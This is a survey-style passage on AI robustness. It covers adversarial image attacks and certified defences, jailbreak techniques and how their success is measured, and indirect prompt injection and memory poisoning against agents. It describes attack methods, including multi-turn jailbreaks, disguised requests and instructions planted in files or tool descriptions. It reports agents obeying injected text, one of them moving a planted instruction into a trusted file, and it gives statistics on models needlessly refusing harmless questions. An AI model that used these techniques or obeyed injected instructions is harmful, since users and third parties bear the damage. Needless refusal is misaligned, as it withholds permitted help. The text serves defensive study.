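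Two other test sets measure distribution shift. For ObjectNet, workers photographed household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, such as a chair lying on its side. ImageNet-V2 has a milder shift, since it consists of new pictures collected by the original ImageNet procedure.

The recent scores below come from *DINOv3* (2025), which compares large vision models.

| Test | Early result | Strong result by August 2025 |
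|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 76.7 (ResNet-50) | 19.6 (DINOv3) |
| ImageNet-A | About 2% correct (DenseNet-121) | 89.0% correct (PEcore) |
| ObjectNet | 40 to 45 points below ImageNet | 80.2% correct (PEcore) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 11 to 14 points below ImageNet | 81.6% correct, 7.7 points below ImageNet (PEcore) |

Newer models do better on ImageNet-A partly because it consists of pictures that one older network misclassified, and networks of a different design make different mistakes. The newer models were also trained on enormous collections of web images, which include plenty of fog and overturned chairs, so these tests differ less from their training data. Even so, the gap on ImageNet-V2 shows that models still make more errors on new pictures of the same general kind.

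Language models that read images handle some distortions much better than others. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested open models on multiple-choice questions about pictures, using 133 kinds and strengths of distortion. Most mild distortions lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. However, mild glass blur, which looks like a view through textured glass, lowered it by about 8 points on average, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Enlarging an image badly or warping it lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. Turning pictures upside down reduced accuracy more than 39 of the 42 distortions did at their highest strength.

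These results make safety testing harder because a developer might reasonably test only conditions that look bad to a person, and so miss a fault in the software that resizes images.

### Whether robustness carries over

Adding random noise to training images does little to protect a classifier against an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network misclassified 89.4% of images altered by the fast gradient sign method. The rate was 86.2% after training with one kind of random noise and 90.4% with another, both with the same limit per pixel as the attack. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. Random noise has almost no average effect on the network's score, so noisy training images rarely contain the changes that an attacker would choose.

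Training a classifier to resist attacks only partly protects it from unintentional failures. Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network did better on noisy and blurred images but worse on images with altered contrast. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) also reports mixed results when the training data contains a misleading clue, such as a background that matches the label in 95% of the pictures. Adversarial training can make a model do worse when the clue no longer predicts the label, though adversarial changes help under certain conditions.

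Nie and colleagues also tested the four families of models in Saxena and colleagues' main comparison, so the two sets of results can be roughly compared. The middle column gives the share of the 133 distortions that reduced a model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its ordinary level.

| Model family | Distortions causing a large loss | Attack success rate at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 3.8% to 5.3% | 88.3% |
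| InternVL3.5 | 8.3% to 9.8% | 90.4% |
| Molmo2 | 4.5% | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 8.3% | 71.4% |

All four families coped with most accidental distortions, but the attack succeeded against all four most of the time. Gemma 3 was among the more fragile under distortion but resisted the attack best. Four families are too few to establish a trend, and the two studies may have used different sizes of the same model. Accuracy on unaltered images is also an unreliable guide to robustness under attack. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, found that Llama 3.2 Vision answered fewer questions correctly than LLaVA-1.5 on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack.

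An attacker can also alter inputs that are already degraded. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) tests this by running projected gradient descent on already corrupted images. Its method, which adjusts only some of a network's weights, kept the highest accuracy in every such test. A developer who tests a model on attacked clear photographs and, separately, on foggy photographs without an attacker would not learn how it handles both problems at once.

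### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, minimises the adversarial risk defined earlier:

min over w of E[ max over δ of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most for the current weights w. In the outer part, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even after that change. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the altered images with their correct labels. If the attack takes ten steps, each update needs about 11 gradient calculations instead of one.

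Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attack, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. They found that networks needed to be considerably larger to withstand attacks than to classify ordinary images. If the search for the most damaging change to each training image misses it, the developer has trained the network against too weak an attacker.

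The defence also makes networks less accurate on ordinary images. One likely reason is that it stops them from relying on the fragile but useful features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Papers on robust models rarely show how large this loss is because they leave out the accuracy of a normally trained network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added this comparison for 186 robust models. Where a normally trained network of exactly the same design was available, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and attack limit. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average loss was 7.9 points and the normal networks typically scored 96%, so the robust models made roughly three times as many mistakes on ordinary images.

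### Certified defences

A certified defence proves that no allowed change to an input can alter the classifier's answer. For the three-input classifier, the absolute values of the weights add up to 6, so a change of at most ε per value can lower the score of 0.5 by at most 6ε. If ε is below 0.083, no such change can flip the answer.

A verifier can calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron in a neural network could take under the allowed changes to an image. If the correct class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest, none of those changes can cause a misclassification. But the ranges include combinations of values that no single image could produce, and this overestimate grows from layer to layer. The verifier may therefore fail to prove that an image is safe even when no attack exists.

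*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test images for which the verifier proves robustness within the limit. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under a real attack with the same limit. Training a network for certification also greatly lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. In 2023 De Palma and colleagues certified about 35% of CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 8/255, with a network that classified about 53% of unaltered images correctly.

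Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for larger networks. The defender adds Gaussian noise of size σ to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half, no change shorter than

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, with Φ⁻¹ as in the earlier formula for the distance to the boundary. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is about 0.58. Because the defender estimates p from a sample, there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that this method certified 49% of ImageNet images at a distance of 0.5. Spread evenly over a typical colour image, a change of that length is about a third of one brightness level per value. No such guarantee covers a sticker, and each answer requires many runs of the network.

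### The record in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. A standard test stops developers from choosing a weak attack to make their defence look good. It can still miss errors that an attack designed for a particular defence would find, so RobustBench also accepts results from such attacks.

The record accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 is 75.28%, according to Bunzel's comparison of July 2026, whose newest models date from 2024. The model that set it has 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. The method replaces internal values that are close to their average over the training set with that average, which blocks many of the small variations that an attacker could use. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026)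 instead ranks a network by Bartoldson's group first. That network reached about 74% in 2024.

The best normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison scored 99.5% on unaltered images. If its accuracy under attack is zero, like that of the standard network described earlier, the record holder makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the inputs. A developer might still prefer the record holder at a much lower rate of attack, because an attacker can time a mistake to do the most harm.

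Perfect robust accuracy may be impossible. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) predicted from the effects of model size, data quantity and data quality that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. In a small study, they estimated that human accuracy would level off at about the same point, because some of the altered images no longer showed their original category. A change of 8/255 can therefore alter the correct label for some of these tiny images, contrary to the usual assumption.

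Defences for image-reading language models are less developed. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that adversarially training a model with an ordinary vision encoder made it worse on both clean and attacked images. Starting from an encoder that had already undergone large-scale adversarial training on images and captions worked much better. This encoder raised accuracy on questions about attacked images by an average of 11.7 points over earlier robust encoders, and adversarially training the whole model added another 4.3 points.

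Malik and colleagues also found that randomly transforming each image before it reaches the model is a defence that takes less computation. Under attack, this raised an ordinary model's performance from almost nothing to about the level of the robust models. Their attacker knew the model's weights but not that the defender would transform the images. An attacker who knew this could design an image to fool the model on average across the transformations, as Athalye and colleagues did with the turtle.

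## Prompts that make a language model break its rules

A language model can get an easy question wrong or refuse a harmless one when nobody is trying to mislead it. A user can also write a prompt that gets the model to answer a question its developer trained it to refuse. All three failures happen at inference and require only a prompt.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those in each group test the same skill with different names, word order or pictures.

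The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, they averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently, it would get all 16 answers right about 61% of the time. The real figures are higher because many errors recur on the same questions.

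Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a small panel had got it wrong, much as ImageNet-A consists of photographs that had fooled an older network. They selected for failure but had no hostile aim. This selection probably exaggerates how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, though 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were complete, so nobody had chosen the questions to defeat those models.

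Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. More reasoning helped little on visual tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. In a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on the visual tasks and worst on the mathematical ones, the reverse of the models' results. Developers therefore can't reliably predict where a model will fail from what they find easy themselves.

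### Sensitivity to wording and needless refusals

Small changes to a question can greatly affect whether a model answers it correctly. In one of Kelly's groups of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question about spatial relations. Models failed it in 78 of 108 tries, and failed the other three questions 11 times in total. In 8% of all wrong answers, the model missed the detail that made the question different, and either gave the solution to a familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise.

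Models are sometimes less sensitive to wording than people are. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people answered reworded questions about values consistently about 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so every time. But reversing the order of the options on a survey question about politics shifted people's answers by 4.4 percentage points and a Mistral model's by 10.6. Answers from OpenAI and Qwen models shifted by half a point or less.

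Some models also refuse questions that carry no risk. Only Anthropic's models refused any of Kelly's questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 1.6% of its tries. Because one refusal fails a whole group, this lowered its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

Needless refusals are harder to avoid when harmless and harmful requests require the same knowledge. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* points out that the biology a model explains to a student could also contribute to misuse. A developer who reduces needless refusals will therefore also increase harmful answers, unless the model gets better at telling such requests apart.

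### When the user is the attacker

When a model miscounts the mugs in a photograph, neither the user nor the developer gets the right answer they both wanted. In a jailbreak, the user gets what they wanted, and the model fails by breaking the developer's rules. The answer may be entirely accurate, and an attacker who wants practical help needs it to be. The person harmed is often someone who never used the model.

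Making a model more capable should reduce its mistakes, but it does not reliably make the model harder to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that capability differences accounted for only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance. He attributed improvements in resistance to engineering effort.

Natanzi and Tang (2026) distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*. Prompt injection covers any case where a model treats an attacker's content as instructions. The two overlap, but in indirect prompt injection the user may be the victim.

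A vulnerability can be defined as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger by accident. A nurse who words a question about overdoses oddly might receive more detail than the developer's rules allow. That failure is unintentional, because the nurse was not trying to get round the rules. If someone else works out that the odd wording stops the model from refusing and uses it for that reason, the same prompt is a jailbreak.

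### How jailbreaks work

In 2023 Wei and colleagues attributed many jailbreaks to conflicting aims in a model's training. Fine-tuning rewards a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests. An attacker can bring these aims into conflict by assigning a role or requiring a format that a refusal would violate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that role-play and structured formats were among the most effective kinds of attack in its tests.

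Safety training also covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining does. A model learns to read many languages, codes and file formats from the web, but it sees fewer and less varied examples of refusal. It may therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

Such disguises can make the answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions using two attacks that split up the request and disguise the answer. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

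Software can search for jailbreaks. An attacker with the model's weights can use gradients, as with images, but a token cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel can, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement tokens are promising. The program tries a batch of them, keeps the one that makes a compliant answer most likely, and repeats. An attacker without the weights can have another language model revise the prompt after each refusal.

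A user can also approach a forbidden subject over several turns. Each message may look harmless alone, and the model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that people using multi-turn attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had kept the success rate of automated single-turn attacks below 10%.

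The effect of attacking over several turns varies between models. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* covers 15 closed models, whose weights the developers keep private. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% in a single turn to 24.68% over several on GPT-5.4, and from 2.19% to 11.16% on Claude Opus 4.5, but it fell on all three versions of Amazon's Nova.

### What counts as success

Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because researchers define success differently. Some count any answer that is not an explicit refusal, some require a substantive attempt to answer, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful purpose. A vague, useless reply would count as a success under the first definition but not the last.

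One benchmark gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. For most subjects, a 2 on either score makes the answer unsafe. Eight open-weight models received 264 hazardous requests, first in plain form and then inside jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Without the plain requests for comparison, the attacks would seem to have caused many unsafe answers that the models would have given anyway.

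Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have resisted the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or refused anything that looked like one. A model trained to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak would also refuse harmless prompts in the same style, so its score would improve while it became less useful.

A single bad answer is also less serious than a universal jailbreak, which Davies compares to a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful, accurate information. Researchers also set different thresholds for calling an attack universal. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) require it to succeed on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons, while Cunningham and colleagues require only that it work consistently on a majority of them.

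### Errors by automated judges

Researchers usually have a language model judge the answers, because there are too many for people to read. An ordinary model may refuse to process harmful text, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes using an uncensored model to avoid this.

Every safe answer that a judge wrongly flags raises the attack success rate, and repeated attempts multiply the problem. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

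1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of p = 0.01, where the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. The same formula applies to a judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, an attack that never works will still appear to succeed on about 60% of requests after 90 attempts at each.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying each reported success rate by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right. If an attack has a reported rate of 80% but only a quarter of the positive verdicts are right, the corrected rate is 20%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after correction. That attack generates many samples and needs only one positive verdict to count as a success. The method does not add back successes that the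 judge missed, so it can underrate an attack.

A comparison between models can be unfair even when the same judge scores all of them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives the example of two judges that often labeled a certain kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may similarly look more successful than they are if they make the model ramble and a judge mistakes the rambling for compliance.

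Maple and colleagues checked their judge against human labels and found that it passed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those error rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge with those error rates would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, about twice the share it flagged under attack. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than most.

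### Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

A developer can add safety classifiers, separate programs that detect and block harmful prompts and answers. These classifiers can stop an answer even when a jailbreak has defeated the model's own refusals. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got past both by scattering a request through innocent text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt.

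Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. They paid people to attack each system with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted the attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The old system had 13 such failures in 695,000 queries and the new one had two in 226,000. At the old rate, the new system would have had about four, so chance could explain the difference. A version that uses less compute had five failures in 569,000 queries, nearly the same rate as the new system, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

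The final system checks every exchange with a probe of the model's internal state, which takes little compute, and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a way to get all eight answers in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That is strong evidence of how well the system resists the people who took part, but outside experts with automated tools had found universal jailbreaks for the preceding version.

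The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the 2025 version. Some of those flags and refusals were presumably correct. These classifiers cover only a few subjects, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave them out. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, though missing classifiers may be only part of the reason.

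### How well current models resist

The company Gray Swan measures the chance that a single attempt gets forbidden help from a model. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put this at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons with GPT-6.2 Astra, and at 5.7% and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. At 1.4% per attempt, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success, though a provider that noticed the attempts could close the account first.

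In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They collected 67 known techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones. The costs are for random search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the estimate for the two strongest models.

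| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that change in response to the target's answers. A fixed set of attacks, like the AutoAttack test for image classifiers, can miss weaknesses that an attacker who studies a particular defence would find. Developers can also tune a defence to a fixed set without making it stronger against other attacks. Adaptive attacks have succeeded against even the best-defended systems. In February 2026, for example, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against them.

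Defences also change. Davies reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours between some models released within six months of each other, although his team eventually broke every system it tested. SecureBio found that models' refusal scores changed from one day to the next as companies adjusted their safeguards.

Claude Fable 5 resisted every attack in the July test, but a cybersecurity jailbreak had succeeded against it in June. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted access to the model because of the jailbreak three days after its release. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

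## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An agent reads emails, files and web pages that its user has never seen, many of them written by strangers. When an attacker hides instructions in this material, which is called indirect prompt injection, the user is usually the victim and may never find out.

### From a planning note to a wrong announcement

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. A user asks an assistant to turn a workshop's planning notes into a public announcement and leave out private contact details. The notes put the workshop in Room 3 at 10 a.m. An attacker has added a one-sentence request to the notes that the announcement give the time as 11 a.m.

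The agent opens the notes with a file-reading tool, which puts their contents in the same stream of text as the user's request. The model may then treat the added sentence as a request rather than only as information. If it does, the model writes "11 a.m.", the agent publishes the announcement from the user's account, and people arrive an hour late.

The attacker didn't need access to the account because the agent was already using it. The same method could put the organiser's private phone number in the announcement. An agent with more tools could be made to do more harm.

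Developers try to create a boundary by labelling each part of the stream with its source, such as the developer, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give text from tools the least authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these labels. They put identical passages of web text under different labels, trained probes to detect the label from a model's internal state, and then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, a probe identified the model's own reasoning with an average probability of 85%. Without labels the figure was 83%, so the model was inferring the source from the style of the text.

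This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% for the injected text that the probes scored as least like a user's to 70% for the text scored as most like it. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues changed the style of injected text but kept its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that style is a cause of the problem.

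### Ways in

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. The paper demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and on code-completion tools. For example, invisible text on a web page could influence the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser. The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would work.

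| Route | How the text reaches the model | How long it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | A search or a link leads the agent to it | While the page is in the session |
| Email | The attacker sends it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox | While the message is in the session |
| Image | A picture or screenshot contains text, perhaps too small for people to notice | While the image is in the session |
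| Tool description | The publisher of a plugin writes it into the text that explains the tool to the model | As long as the tool is connected |
| Retrieved document | Software searches a document store and adds matching passages to the prompt | Whenever a search finds the document |
| Stored memory | The agent loads notes from earlier sessions | Until someone deletes it |

Poisoning a document store does not change the model's weights, so once the owner deletes the poisoned document, later searches will not return it. But this attack is easier than poisoning training data, because a single document may be enough if it matches a question users often ask.

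A tool description can affect an agent even if the agent never uses the tool, because the model reads the descriptions to decide which tool to call. Microsoft warns that a malicious server can use this to override the behaviour of a trusted server connected to the same agent.

### Attacks that outlast the session

Many injections stop working when the session ends, but an instruction that the agent copies into its memory can affect later sessions in which the user never opens the original page. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares this difference to an older distinction in web security between reflected and stored cross-site scripting. In a reflected attack, malicious code runs when a victim follows a particular link, while in a stored attack the code stays on the site and runs for later visitors.

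They tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, working in the files of an invented software engineer. Early attempts to make the agents write outside text into their own memory files did not easily succeed, so the main experiments began with the instruction already in a file, as if the user had copied a configuration from a public website. The table shows the share of ten trials in which each model followed the instruction.

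| Model | Add code that prints a private key | Install a package with known flaws | Recommend a certain credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The stronger models rejected the obviously dangerous request but often accepted the one that looked like routine setup. GPT-5.2's 0% rate for installing the package is misleading, because the model treated the instruction as legitimate even though it didn't carry it out. In one case it moved the instruction to a more trusted file that loads automatically.

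A model that refuses a planted instruction may still leave it in place, and a weaker model could follow it in a later session. When Gadgil and colleagues ran several sessions in a row with the same attack, Opus 4.7 left the planted text in place in 97% of cases. It sometimes warned the user and asked whether to delete the text, which is reasonable caution about someone else's files. An attack can also become more effective over successive sessions. The success rate of the private key attack on Haiku rose from 60% in the first session to 100% in the second, apparently because the first had left similar code in the project for Haiku to imitate.

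Microsoft describes memory poisoning as more practical than these early attempts suggest. Its red team often combined memory poisoning with injections from outside content, and needed only one success to affect later sessions. The results may differ because of the systems tested, since an agent that automatically saves what it learns is easier to poison than one that treats its memory files as privileged.

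### Obeying an innocent sentence

An agent can make the same mistake when nobody is attacking it. Suppose the workshop notes contain a line from the organiser to a colleague: "Email the draft to all members tonight." If the assistant sends the email, it has followed an instruction that wasn't meant for it, as in an injection, but the failure is unintentional because nobody was trying to misdirect it.

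Telling an agent to ignore every instruction in a document would not solve this, because a user who asks for help installing a program, for example, wants the agent to follow the installation guide, even though a stranger wrote it. Whether the agent should follow an instruction depends on what the user asked for, and the user may not have said enough for the agent to tell.

Greshake and colleagues point to early accidents of this kind that involved no adversarial prompting. Bing Chat produced unsettling replies soon after its launch, and material it had retrieved sometimes triggered hostile behaviour. Search chatbots also cited one another's false claims.

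Agents also often misunderstand their tasks or fail to finish them. In *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 18 models completed an average of 63% of 40 jobs, such as fixing software and organising files, when there was no attack. To avoid counting such failures as successful attacks, Gong's group ran each task with and without the injection and excluded any error that occurred both times.

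An attack can be harder to notice than an accident because the agent may do everything else correctly. GPT-5 followed injected instructions in 26.3% of Nguyen's attacked runs, often treating them as necessary steps in the job. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of those runs, about as often as it did without an attack.

### How often attacks succeed

Success rates vary greatly with what the attacker can see, how many attempts count and what the attacker wants the agent to do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that Gray Swan ran in late 2025, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

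The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are low partly because they include every failed experiment. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini in all 37. The participants had advantages that a real attacker often lacks, such as seeing the agent's conversation before writing the injection.

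Attacks that beat a strong model often worked on others too. The 44 attacks that worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those collected from the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attacker who can beat the best-defended model may therefore not need to know which model a company uses.

Newer models resist familiar attacks well. Gong's group tested whether they also resist injections that change only a small part of a correct answer. They placed one instruction at a random position in a document and gave each kind of attack three tries. Some instructions were unrelated to the task, such as to advertise a product, while others were to include a wrong detail or make a harmful change in an otherwise suitable answer.

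| Model | Unrelated instruction | Wrong detail | Harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

A test with only unrelated instructions would have made GPT-5.6 Sol look almost immune. The models ran with little or no reasoning, so they might do better at their normal settings. Human reviewers also disagreed that the details were wrong in about 9% of a sample, too few to explain the gap. Many of the errors would be minor, though a wrong dose or payment date might not be.

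Nguyen's group tested agents that control a computer by typing commands. Across 19 models and 56 kinds of attack, the average success rate was 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut many of its runs short, so that figure is not evidence of resistance. The software around the model also mattered. When the group repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code or Codex, only 22% worked again. Some of that drop would probably occur on any rerun, since attacks that work once often fail the next time.

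Attackers can also train a model to write injections. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports automated attacks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Within ten tries, the attacks succeeded in 3.3% of cases with Claude Opus 4.5 and 93.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that training an attacker against GPT-5.6 Terra raised its success rate on that model from 6.1% to 45.0%. The trained attacker also succeeded against the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol in 7.3% of cases within ten tries. Training directly against Sol might similarly find more weaknesses.

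### Incidents and Microsoft's 2026 update

Several cases show that these attacks can work outside a benchmark. Ye's group cites a 2025 demonstration in which attackers used an emailed invitation to locate a person, extract data and turn on a boiler. Gadgil's group describes how Cisco used a malicious software package to alter Claude Code's memory in every project on a computer, a vulnerability Anthropic has since patched. It also cites a report by the security company Snyk of a real campaign in which malicious add-ons altered agents' memory files.

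OpenAI tested an attack on an agent that runs a vending machine business in the company's office and takes messages from customers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated attacker practised in a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attacker sent the message directly instead of hiding it in a document, but as with hidden instructions, the agent accepted a false claim about who had written it.

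Microsoft added seven categories to its list of agent failures in June 2026, after a year of attacking deployed agents. It also drew on the growth of two widely used technologies: OpenClaw, an open-source system launched in January 2026 for building agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools.

| New category | What happens | Evidence from Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
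| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, tool or prompt template from outside contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to fit the task redirect the agent to another goal | No separate finding |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and another agent does not check | No separate finding |
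| Computer use agent visual attack | Something on the screen looks innocent to people but contains instructions for the agent | Experience with agents now in commercial use |
| Session context contamination | Material introduced early in a session biases later steps | Highly effective and hard to detect |
| MCP or plugin abuse | A tool's description or server gives the agent hostile instructions | 99 published vulnerabilities in MCP software in 2025 |
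| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, memory or system prompt structure | Needed in many of the most damaging attacks |

The evidence shows that skilled attackers can cause several of these failures in real products, but it doesn't show how common the failures are. Microsoft describes its red team's results with phrases such as "high frequency" instead of counts. The plugin figure includes ordinary password-stealing programs, and the 99 vulnerabilities may include conventional bugs. Disclosure can also happen without an attack. Red teamers often obtained the details by asking, and a curious customer could do the same.

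### Training a model to resist

One defence is to train the model on attacks until it ignores them. Wallace's group at OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside several defending models. The attacker earned a reward when its injection worked, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Rewarding task completion as well as resistance makes a defender less likely to learn to refuse everything. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

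GPT-5.6 resisted all the attacks from Gray Swan's competition, and new attacks by GPT-Red in similar scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time. On harder attacks and types of task that the group had kept out of training, it resisted between just over half and 89% of the time. These results may be consistent with the 33% in Gong's test for wrong details, because OpenAI's examples of training attacks involve stealing data, running hostile code and deleting files rather than changing a time in an announcement, and its tests allowed the model more reasoning than Gong's did.

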